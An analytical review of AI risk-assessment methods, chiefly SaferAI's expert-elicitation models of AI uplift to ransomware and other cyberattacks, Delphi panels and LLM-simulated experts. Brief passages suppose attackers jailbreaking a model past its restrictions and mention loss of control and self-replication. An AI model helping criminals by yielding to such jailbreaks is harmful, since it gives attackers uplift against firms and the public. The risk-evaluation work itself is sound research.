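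AI developers have no blueprint of the model itself, but they can map the people, software and procedures around it. They can use this map much as an engineer uses a design, at least for accidents and failures inside the company. It is less useful for analysing misuse by criminals elsewhere, because developers know little about how those criminals are organised.

The list of losses is another weak point. *From Silos to Systems* explains that engineers have traditionally applied STPA where people agree on what counts as unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. People agree much less about what is unsafe in AI. All six losses in Mylius's demonstration fall on the AI company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. He notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses, such as damage to national security.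 An analyst who considered only the company's losses would have little reason to look for harm to the public unless it led to a lawsuit or bad press. A later paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), applies Leveson's approach to a broader danger by examining how people could lose control of AI systems.

### Building scenarios that are easy to quantify

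Touzet and colleagues include STPA in their review and note that analysts of complex systems often combine several techniques. They mainly recommend linking scenario building closely to risk estimation. Analysts would map the pathways with fault trees or event trees, in a form that is easy to quantify, and then calculate the risk with tools such as Bayesian networks. They praise Wisakanto and colleagues for moving in this direction. They also want analysts to update their models regularly and focus particularly on rare, catastrophic outcomes, which are easy to underestimate when time is short.

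The recommendation is meant to fix a real problem. Touzet and colleagues complain that researchers often quantify whatever they can already measure, when the scenario should determine what they measure. But building scenarios with quantification in mind can introduce the same bias at an earlier stage. It would be hard to put a useful probability on the delayed shutdown in Mylius's example, because it depends on how a particular company's managers behave under pressure. An analyst who wanted to quantify every step might leave it out, even though the company could find the weakness and give its security staff more authority without estimating a probability.

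Touzet and colleagues accept that some risks suit qualitative treatment and warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight. For risk identification, it seems safer to write down scenarios, including those that are hard to quantify, before deciding which ones to quantify.

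## How expert panels are run and what they are asked

After analysts write down a scenario, SaferAI and others ask panels of experts to put numbers on it. Organisers could also ask a panel to suggest scenarios before this step.

For the dental supplier, the organisers could give a panel of security specialists any of three tasks:

- propose hazards: "How might someone get hold of this firm's customer records?"
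- rank hazards on a list: "Here are eight ways someone might get hold of the records. Which are the most serious?"
- estimate a parameter: "If a criminal group has an AI model that finds software flaws, what is its chance of getting in through the login page?"

Suppose one of the specialists knows that the payroll company has access to the firm's systems. She will probably mention this if the organisers ask her to propose hazards, but if they ask only about the login page, she can answer well without mentioning it.

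### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In 1963 two of them, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, published an account of an early experiment in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The organisers kept the experts apart and questioned them over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers passed on information and reasoning from other experts without naming the source, and the experts could then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for junior experts to disagree with famous ones and for famous experts to change their position.

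The classical form of the method begins with an open round, in which the organisers send out a broad question and the experts write down whatever they think belongs on the list. The organisers merge the replies into a questionnaire, which the panel rates in later rounds. Many organisers now skip the open round and start from a list they have compiled from published work. This saves a round, but the panel then rates items it did not propose.

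In their 2023 review of risk assessment techniques for AI developers, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett class Delphi as a technique for risk analysis, not risk identification, for which they suggest scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams and taxonomies. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, likewise cite the review as discussing Delphi among techniques for analysis and evaluation. This classification fits how AI researchers have mostly used Delphi, but it would fit less well for a panel with an open first round, which would also identify risks.

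### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI uses a modified Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, after its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and makes an estimate alone.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

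Delphi organisers often hope that the panel will converge on an answer, but the IDEA protocol doesn't require the experts to agree. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people question their own reasoning, and the organisers keep any remaining disagreement in the result. Because the experts talk to one another directly, however, the protocol brings back some of the social pressure that the RAND researchers wanted to avoid.

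The protocol also breaks each estimate into four questions. In the ransomware scenario, an expert might answer them like this (the numbers are invented):

- What is the lowest plausible chance that the group gets into the firm's network? 50 per cent.
- What is the highest plausible chance? 80 per cent.
- What is your best guess? 65 per cent.
- How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures? 80 per cent.

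People asked for a single number, or for a range at a fixed level of confidence, tend to give answers that are too precise. Asking about the two extremes makes experts consider how the answer could be much lower or much higher than their first guess. The organisers then use each expert's stated confidence to interpret the range. An expert who is 80 per cent sure that the true value lies between 50 and 80 sees a one-in-five chance that it lies outside that range. If another expert gave the same range but was only 60 per cent sure, SaferAI would fit a wider curve to that answer.

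### Asking about an AI system that doesn't exist yet

To learn how each parameter changes as AI improves, SaferAI asks experts about a series of imaginary AI systems, each more capable than the last. SaferAI describes each system by the hardest benchmark task the system can solve. It then asks what the parameter would be if attackers had full use of an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty and no harder.

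Murray and colleagues define "could solve" as succeeding more than 90% of the time, both on the named task and on easier ones. The hypothetical system mostly fails on harder tasks. They encourage the experts to think about what else such a system could probably do, because solving a puzzle is of little use to a ransomware group in itself. The factors experts should consider also depend on the parameter they are estimating. For the number of groups, these factors include whether the AI would attract less skilled criminals. For damage, they include everything the AI did earlier in the attack that might raise the ransom.

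The methodology paper considers three other kinds of evidence about a system's abilities. Red teaming and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, give an expert more information than a benchmark does. But they are expensive, and their results apply to one model that may soon be out of date. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce for statistics. Benchmarks are cheap, and developers can run the same one on every new model. SaferAI looks for benchmarks that other researchers take seriously, that contain tasks relevant to the scenario, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum. If every model scored nearly 100 per cent, the scores could not distinguish between them.

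The method needs the tasks in order of difficulty. For Cybench, a natural measure is how long the fastest human team took to solve each task in a hacking competition. Most benchmarks have no similar measure, so SaferAI has a language model rank the tasks in three ways. First, the model scores the difficulty of each task separately. Second, it repeatedly picks and removes the easiest task left in the full set. Third, it does the same starting with the hardest.

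SaferAI combines the three rankings with a Borda count, which adds up each task's positions. Suppose two rankings order three tasks X, Y, Z from easiest to hardest, and the third orders them X, Z, Y. X gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points, Y gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and Z gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the final order is X, Y, Z. Human specialists then rank the tasks as a check, and SaferAI reports that their ranking closely matched the combined one.

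An expert could not answer the question for all 40 tasks in Cybench, so SaferAI picks about five, spaced evenly along the ranking. It swaps a task for its neighbour if that would bring in a different skill. It then interpolates the values between the chosen tasks. If the experts' answers average 60 per cent for one task and 70 per cent for the next, an AI system halfway between the two would get an estimate of about 65 per cent.

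All of this assumes that a system able to solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones. That was roughly true of the models that British and American government testers tried on Cybench in late 2024. The models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 32 minutes, and only a few of the longer ones. But a model could still fail up to three of the shorter tasks that the ranking implies it can solve.

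### The March 2025 pilot

SaferAI first tried the method in a two-hour online workshop. In the scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted fake emails to staff at an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware once its emails have worked. SaferAI told them that this chance was 25 per cent without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

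SaferAI also told the experts to assume that the group could use the AI model's abilities, either by talking the model out of its restrictions or by having a copy of its weights. Their estimates therefore leave out the effect of the developer's safeguards. An analyst who wanted to include it could write

P = a × p + (1 − a) × 0.25,

where a is the chance that the group gets access, p is the experts' estimate and 0.25 is the baseline, which applies to a group that the safeguards keep out. If p is 60 per cent and the safeguards stop half of such groups, P is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 42.5 per cent.

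SaferAI invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI from think tanks, universities, research labs and government. Eleven accepted, nine took part, and two of those had to leave after an hour. SaferAI later discarded the answers of two more, who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the three hardest tasks therefore come from five people.

The organisers split the experts into two groups, keeping people from the same organisation apart. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The table gives each group's average final estimate for the four easier tasks, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

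| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Across both groups, the experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models of the time, 5 to 10 percentage points above the baseline. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the benchmark, they put it at 40 to 65 per cent.

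The groups started close together and moved apart because they disagreed about what the tasks measure. Members of Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model able to solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Members of Group B thought that real malware development is messier than self-contained competition puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. A benchmark with more puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement. SaferAI recommends uplift studies, which would test the relevant step of the attack more directly.

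On the easiest task, one member of Group B first answered 75 per cent, when everyone else was between 25 and 35, and came down to 30 after five minutes of discussion. That looks more like a misunderstanding cleared up than a change of mind about malware. Ranking tasks by time also has a weakness. Group A gave a slightly lower estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although Unbreakable had taken the fastest team nearly three times as long. One member explained that Unbreakable was more tedious and needed less creativity.

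The participants asked for details that the scenario lacked, such as how well the company defends itself, how long the group has, and whether the AI solves the task every time or only once in many attempts. Organisers can use such questions to improve a scenario. But these questions were about the scenario the participants had been given, and nobody at the workshop had the job of suggesting a different one.

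### The December 2025 panel

By December, SaferAI had made the exercise much more demanding. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on the small-firm ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues describe two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion of the main disagreements in between.

The new procedure addressed several complaints from the pilot. The scenario came with a detailed profile of the attackers and the firm, and the nine-in-ten rule specified how reliably the imaginary AI solves its hardest task. The experts received base rates, incident reports and accounts of similar attacks, along with advice on forecasting and short exercises in judging their own confidence. Skilled forecasters questioned their reasoning during the discussion. The experts made their estimates in their own time over a longer period, instead of in 15-minute slots.

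SaferAI asked each expert for new estimates of ten parameters in this scenario at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates per round. Each estimate has four parts, so a complete set of answers would contain 200 numbers per round, or 400 over the two rounds. SaferAI kept the same experts for the whole scenario, because someone who has thought about one stage is better prepared to judge the next.

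According to the methodology paper, one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. At that rate, a single panel could need nine months to work through all nine cyber scenarios, and new AI models would appear in the meantime. SaferAI used the human panel for only one scenario and used language models to simulate experts for the others. The time required also explains why each parameter depends on a single benchmark. With two benchmarks of five levels each, the experts would have to consider 25 cases for every parameter instead of five.

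The experts' answers differed much more on quantities, such as the number of groups or the amount of damage, than on probabilities, which can't go above 100 per cent. The answers also differed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The experts varied in how sure they were of their own ranges.

Both SaferAI panels were asked to estimate parameters. The four specialists who helped choose the scenarios did something closer to proposing hazards. SaferAI does not describe any step that would have let the nine estimators add a route missing from the model.

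### A panel that ranks a fixed list

A team from MIT and the University of Queensland gave its panel a much broader subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

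The experts rated the 24 risk categories in MIT's AI Risk Repository. Each rated only the categories they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In later rounds, they saw the distribution of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers.

The experts judged how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue as they are, with no further AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

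For each risk and scenario, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who put 5, 10, 30, 35 and 20 points on the five levels (invented figures) would have given the risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of

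0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.55.

The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were as follows.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

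The risks have almost the same mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ considerably. A government most concerned with the worst outcomes would rank false information well below weapons and cyberattacks, although their mean severity scores differ by only 0.05.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief and warn against combining them to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and probably depend on one another.

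The panel also judged that people who use AI or are affected by its decisions are the most vulnerable, and it assigned most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. It rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed industries.

This study is an example of ranking a list, because its main product is an order of priority, although the experts also estimated probabilities for broad categories. The categories are different kinds of thing. "Dangerous capabilities" is a hazard, "environmental harm" is a harm, and "competitive dynamics" is a pressure that could make many other risks worse. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing a chatbot. An expert can say that this category worries her more than false information, but readers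 can't tell from her rating which attack she has in mind.

Participants could not add to the list of 24 risk categories. The team fixed it before the first round, and the published procedure has no step for extending it. Even when the team asked all the experts for the three risks that concerned them most, they had to choose from those 24. The team wanted categories that covered the whole subject without duplication, and it considered the repository the most comprehensive source available. It also worried about the burden on participants. Each risk required 30 judgements: two severity distributions, seven ratings of who is vulnerable, seven of who is responsible, and 14 of how exposed each industry is. The average participant claimed expertise in about eight risks, so answering in full would have taken around 250 judgements.

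Finer categories would have multiplied the number of questions, but asking what was missing from the list would have added only one. Some experts used the space for written comments to challenge the categories. One wrote that the study would "need another type of AI ecosystem actor" for people subject to an AI-assisted decision, such as someone refused a loan, though the category of "affected stakeholders" arguably includes them. Others found that they couldn't sensibly rate risks to the welfare of AI systems, because the severity scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. The team left that risk out of its main charts and explained why.

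## How far the estimates can be trusted

SaferAI ran its nine cyber models for three situations: attackers with no meaningful help from AI, attackers with full use of the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical AI that reliably solves even the hardest tasks SaferAI chose from Cybench and BountyBench. In seven of the models, the estimated average yearly loss was higher with the October 2025 AI than without AI. It was lower in the other two, which cover ransomware against a large firm and espionage by a leading state. With the hypothetical AI, the estimates rose well above the October 2025 level.

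Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They think the models can already help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first, but some of the problems with the numbers affect the comparisons too.

### What the nine models show

AI available in October 2025 added most to the risk in the scenario where an amateur sends deceptive emails and then redirects invoice payments. The simulated experts reasoned that AI already helps criminals write personalized messages and research the recipients. Otherwise, the results show no clear link between an attacker's skill and the amount of uplift.

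No single factor drove the increases either. SaferAI divided the credit among the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage. Because these multiply, it compared their logarithms:

shareᵢ = 100 × ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ) / Σⱼ |ln(Uⱼ / Bⱼ)|,

where Bᵢ is the average value of factor i without AI and Uᵢ the average with it. A factor that doubles gets the same credit whichever factor it is, and one that falls gets a negative share. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the most likely values would give the chance of success a little over half the credit and the number of groups about a fifth. Across the nine scenarios, the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

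Five stages of an attack account for most of the change in its chance of success: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. This is partly a result of SaferAI's procedure, because stages that SaferAI did not re-estimate could not show any uplift. In the small-firm ransomware model, SaferAI re-estimated only these five stages.

The paired scenarios' results were mixed on whether AI lets attackers attack larger targets. The estimated number of ransomware groups attacking small firms rose as AI improved, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For electricity companies, the estimated number of attackers grew faster for the large target, while successful attacks grew faster for the small one.

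### Why two estimates fell

Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the lower estimates for large-firm ransomware and espionage. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small reductions compound when the factors are multiplied. If all four factors fall by 10 per cent, the total falls by 34 per cent.

The other cause is that the language model simulating the experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates. Many baseline estimates are skewed, with a long tail of high values that pulls up the average, and the narrower ranges removed that tail. Suppose the most likely number of groups in the baseline is 10, but a long tail raises the average to 16. A simulated expert then raises the most likely number to 12 but gives a range from almost 0 to 24. The average is now (0 + 4 × 12 + 24)/6, or 12, so the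 risk model records a fall of a quarter even though the expert predicted more groups.

The same effects lowered individual factors in three more scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed those reductions. SaferAI's comparisons between scenarios are therefore less reliable than its advice suggests, because a scenario with a heavily skewed baseline can look safer than one with a symmetrical baseline for reasons unrelated to AI.

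### Language models as experts

SaferAI turned to simulated experts because human ones are scarce. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for its panel on small-firm ransomware, and nine accepted. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues more generally for using language models instead, because they have absorbed a great deal of technical writing and are cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates that others can reproduce and audit. The argument depends on whether the models' forecasting ability extends to risk estimation.

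In SaferAI's version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented specialists, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. The instructions gave each specialist a bias, such as the defender's tendency to make conservative estimates of what attackers can do. For each estimate, the model received the baseline, broke the benchmark task into steps, judged how hard they were, made a first estimate, considered what its range implied and gave a final answer. SaferAI used only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

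Small-firm ransomware is the only scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. If their estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage were each half the humans', their total would be one-eighth as large. The humans estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

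The agreement between human and simulated experts on the probabilities is encouraging, but some of it may come from the baseline figures both groups started from. A stage with a baseline of 70 per cent, for example, leaves little room to differ. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly only because one language model simulated all five.

The simulated experts sometimes gave a more capable AI a lower estimate. In the ransomware scenario, they put the share of victims who pay at 34 per cent with the AI of October 2025 and 30 per cent with the hypothetical AI, which can do everything the first can. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant the named task was, or may have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than they had in their ranking. They also note that the human experts saw all the tasks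 together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

If the humans' estimates of the quantities are right, the other eight models probably underestimate the risk. But nobody knows the correct values, so the comparison can't show which group was closer.

### Defining the best AI of October 2025

The estimates also depend on how SaferAI converted benchmark results into a level of capability. On BountyBench, the best agent it knew of had found the flaws in five tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's difficulty ranking. SaferAI added these positions to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that. Positions 1 to 14 add up to 105, so it treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

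The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The simulated experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI with quite different abilities from the real agent. SaferAI acknowledges that the procedure is imperfect. It adds that the agent had three tries at each task, which overstates its ability, and that the public results did not yet include newer models, which probably made the estimate of current AI too low.

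The two panels also considered different levels of AI capability. The human panel considered an AI whose hardest solvable Cybench task took the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the simulated panel considered one whose hardest solvable task took 43 minutes. The human panel still predicted the larger increase in risk.

### Checks on the human experts

SaferAI had no correct answers to check its human panel against, so it tested whether the experts' confidence was consistent. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it and should give a wide range. SaferAI therefore measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened as the expert's best guesses moved away from the average, and 0 would mean no relationship.

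The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly, while others hardly did so. However, an expert with better information than the rest could be right to disagree confidently, and experts with perfect scores could still all be wrong.

The experts differed most on quantities, partly because they disagreed about how crime works. Some said the hardest part of entering the ransomware trade is getting a larger gang to accept you, which AI does little to change. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code and work without a gang, though a group with no reputation may struggle to make its threats credible. An expert's view on this could easily change the estimated number of groups severalfold.

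Some answers also suggested carelessness or misunderstanding. One expert gave a value one-third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The panel's estimates of total risk were so skewed that the average lay above the middle half of the simulated results. SaferAI reports uplift as a ratio of averages, so its headline figure for this panel depends heavily on a minority of very high outcomes.

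Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes how SaferAI tested one of its baseline reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was to review, along with the reasons given for them, without telling him. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that he was reading critically, but a reviewer who noticed only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The test also covered only the baseline, where an expert can compare a figure with past attacks. It provides little evidence about whether anyone can spot a wrong estimate for an AI that doesn't exist.

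### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a stricter approach. The organisers mix in questions from the experts' field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. If an expert gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert with only ten hits is overconfident. Each expert then receives a weight:

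w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise,

where C measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match the true answers, I rewards narrow ranges, and α is a minimum standard. An expert can't earn much weight by giving ranges so wide that they are always right.

Panels run this way have repeatedly included respected specialists whose ranges missed the true value far more often than they expected. Weighting experts by their scores has generally produced better estimates than weighting them equally, although statisticians disagree about how much of the advantage carries over to new questions. SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. It could ask its panel to predict, say, the share of ransomware victims who will pay next quarter, and weight the experts by their accuracy. That would test their knowledge of ransomware, but not their ability to judge what a much better AI would change.

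### A forecast of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

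According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. Testing connected with the study suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in 2025.

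The risk was not necessarily already 1.5 per cent, because the experts gave that figure while imagining an ability that most of them thought was years away. They may have pictured a world in which AI had advanced in many other respects too. If they had known that an existing model could pass the test, some might have considered it a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed. SaferAI's experts face the same difficulty when they infer a whole set of abilities from one benchmark task.

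Experience will not soon show which estimate is more accurate, because ten years without such an epidemic would favour the 0.3 per cent estimate over the 1.5 per cent estimate by odds of only about 1.13 to 1. The study is outside evidence that specialists expect AI to raise a serious risk and that they can badly misjudge what AI can already do, but it can't show that their probabilities are accurate.

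### Whether multiplying steps makes the total too low

SaferAI's method has a possible bias that a direct question avoids. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and pass each of nine stages 90 per cent of the time, while the rest pass each stage 50 per cent of the time (invented figures). The average chance at any one stage, taken alone, is 70 per cent, and 0.7 multiplied by itself nine times is 4 per cent. The true success rate is

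(0.9⁹ + 0.5⁹) / 2 ≈ 0.19,

or nearly five times as high. By the later stages, nearly all the groups still in the attack are skilled, so the estimates for those stages should be close to 90 per cent. An expert who keeps thinking of the average group will go badly wrong without making an unreasonable estimate at any stage.

SaferAI guards against this by telling experts to assume that the attack succeeded at the previous stage. The instruction is right, but an expert has to apply it correctly dozens of times. Mistakes in applying it might help explain why SaferAI's ransomware baseline has far fewer successes per group than the victim data implied, though that data could also be wrong.

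Multiplication can exaggerate a risk as easily as understate it. If an expert sets all nine probabilities 5 per cent too high, the product will be 55 per cent too high. Underestimation is the greater concern because forgetting that the probabilities are conditional and leaving out methods both lower the total.

### Asking for the total directly

An alternative is to describe an AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could allow for things that SaferAI's equation omits, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or firms improving their defences. They could also use everything known about the model instead of inferring its abilities from a benchmark.

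Narrow questions, however, make it easier to see where experts disagree. If two experts estimate total damage directly and give $100 million and $2 billion, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, or whether they imagined different attacks.

Experts may accept every step and still reject the total because they think the equation leaves out something important. Their agreement on the steps then hides a disagreement about the equation's structure, which the organisers chose. SaferAI could check for this by asking one panel to estimate the steps and another to estimate the total directly, then investigating any large gap. It has not yet done so, and until someone does, there is no good reason to consider either method more accurate for AI-enabled cybercrime.

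### Numbers without a tested method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people trust probabilities because most come from a sound method, such as an insurer's accident records or a physical model of asteroid impacts. Estimates of human extinction from AI are based on neither. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median among skilled forecasters was 0.38 per cent. They still disagreed this much after months of trying to persuade one another.

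A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare dangers can be trusted, because someone who greatly exaggerates those dangers could still have an excellent record on ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

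The objection applies only partly to SaferAI. In a preface to the 2026 repost, Narayanan and Kapoor limit it to existential risk and say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Ransomware is common, and SaferAI's baseline uses records of real attacks, though the records are patchy. The uplift estimates have a weaker basis, particularly for the hypothetical AI. No records exist of what criminals do with such a system, so these estimates rest on expert judgement, and running a simulation with 100,000 samples adds no evidence.

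In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the original essay, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who gets things right. SaferAI defends its numbers similarly. A developer's claim that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to disprove, but if SaferAI predicts ten times the damage and the damage stays the same, it knows it must review its risk model. Published figures also let critics dispute particular estimates, such as the ten ransomware groups in the baseline.

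Numerical estimates can be proved wrong, which is a good reason to publish them, and the detailed criticisms of SaferAI's work are possible largely because it published its numbers. But the estimates aren't credible until someone has tried to prove them wrong, and SaferAI had not yet compared its models with incident data.

### Whether ransomware records could test the models

The estimates could be tested against a real model once one matches the hypothetical AI, which may happen soon. The best score on Cybench rose from 12.5 per cent in May 2024 to about 55 per cent in late 2025. To meet SaferAI's condition, a model would have to reliably solve the hardest task chosen from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. On BountyBench, the best agent SaferAI knew of had found only 12.5 per cent of the flaws. OpenAI's description of Astra's hacking abilities suggests that the strongest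 models of 2026 are much closer to meeting the condition, but confirming this would require their scores on both benchmarks.

If a model meets the condition, the predicted rise in ransomware may still be hard to see. The simulated experts' most likely values imply that successful attacks in the small-firm scenario would rise from 128 to about 595 a year, and ransoms from about $21 million to $112 million. That increase of roughly $90 million is 11 per cent of the $813 million that ransomware victims paid in total in 2024. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments vary widely from year to year, and police action against one large gang, such as the operation that disrupted LockBit in February 2024, could hide a change of that size. Someone testing the prediction would need to count attacks on small firms through known software flaws rather than look at the total for all ransomware.

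A year without a rise in attacks would not necessarily refute SaferAI's estimates. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders don't react. If attacks didn't rise, the developer's safeguards might have worked, firms might have repaired their systems faster, or criminals might have been slow to change their habits. A fair test would have to measure criminals' access to the AI as well as the number of attacks.

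The human panel's estimates would be easier to test because they are larger. If ransoms in this one scenario rose by ten times as much as the simulated experts' figures imply, the extra $900 million would more than double total ransom payments, and investigators would almost certainly notice.

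## Whether decomposition and panels find new hazards

Every estimate in SaferAI's nine cyber models could be accurate, and the models could still leave out the attack that does the most harm. Analysts can improve a list of risks by making three kinds of discovery:

- a new risk category: a kind of harm that was not on the list;
- a new pathway: another route to a harm that was already on the list;
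- a new factor: something that changes how likely or how damaging a known pathway is.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes past oversights by experts. Scientists missed a whole category of harm from the insecticide DDT, which came into wide use before they had even considered that it might have side effects. The designers of the DC-10 airliner missed a new pathway to a familiar kind of accident because they did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer but introduced a new factor by encouraging people to build on the flood plain, and average yearly losses went up.

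In AI, the long-context example from SaferAI's framework is a new factor, and the payroll company in the dental supplier example is a new pathway. Self-replication was a new category when someone first described it.

### The argument for discovery

SaferAI says its methodology is meant to map every possible risk scenario for an AI model. It doesn't set out an argument that the methodology can do this, but such an argument would need roughly five premises:

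1. The starting dimensions cover the possibilities.
2. Pruning removes nothing important.
3. The steps in each scenario include every route to the harm.
4. Experts notice what is missing.
5. New findings return to the list.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the list is complete from the start. If any of them fails, premises 4 and 5 together could still make it complete. Finding a single new hazard requires much less, because one observant expert may be enough if somebody writes down what she says. The methods could therefore help find new hazards even if the list is far from complete.

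### Whether the starting dimensions cover the possibilities

SaferAI's grid combines lists of actors, targets and attack types, so an entry missing from one list removes every combination that would include it. For example, with invented figures, if each list contains nine of the ten relevant entries, the grid contains 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 of the 1,000 relevant combinations, or 73 per cent.

The grid is more helpful for finding new pathways because it pairs actors with targets that nobody had thought to pair and shows which cells are empty. Laying out SaferAI's scenarios by actor and target shows that none of them covers transport or emergency services. Someone who simply thought of nine attacks would not see what they had left out. An analyst could then check whether AI now makes the attack in each empty cell possible.

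The grid cannot reveal new categories of hazard, because all three lists describe attacks and SaferAI had already decided to measure harm in dollars. For example, it has no cell for an accident without an attacker. Murray and colleagues accept part of this limit, and do not claim that their methodology works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market.

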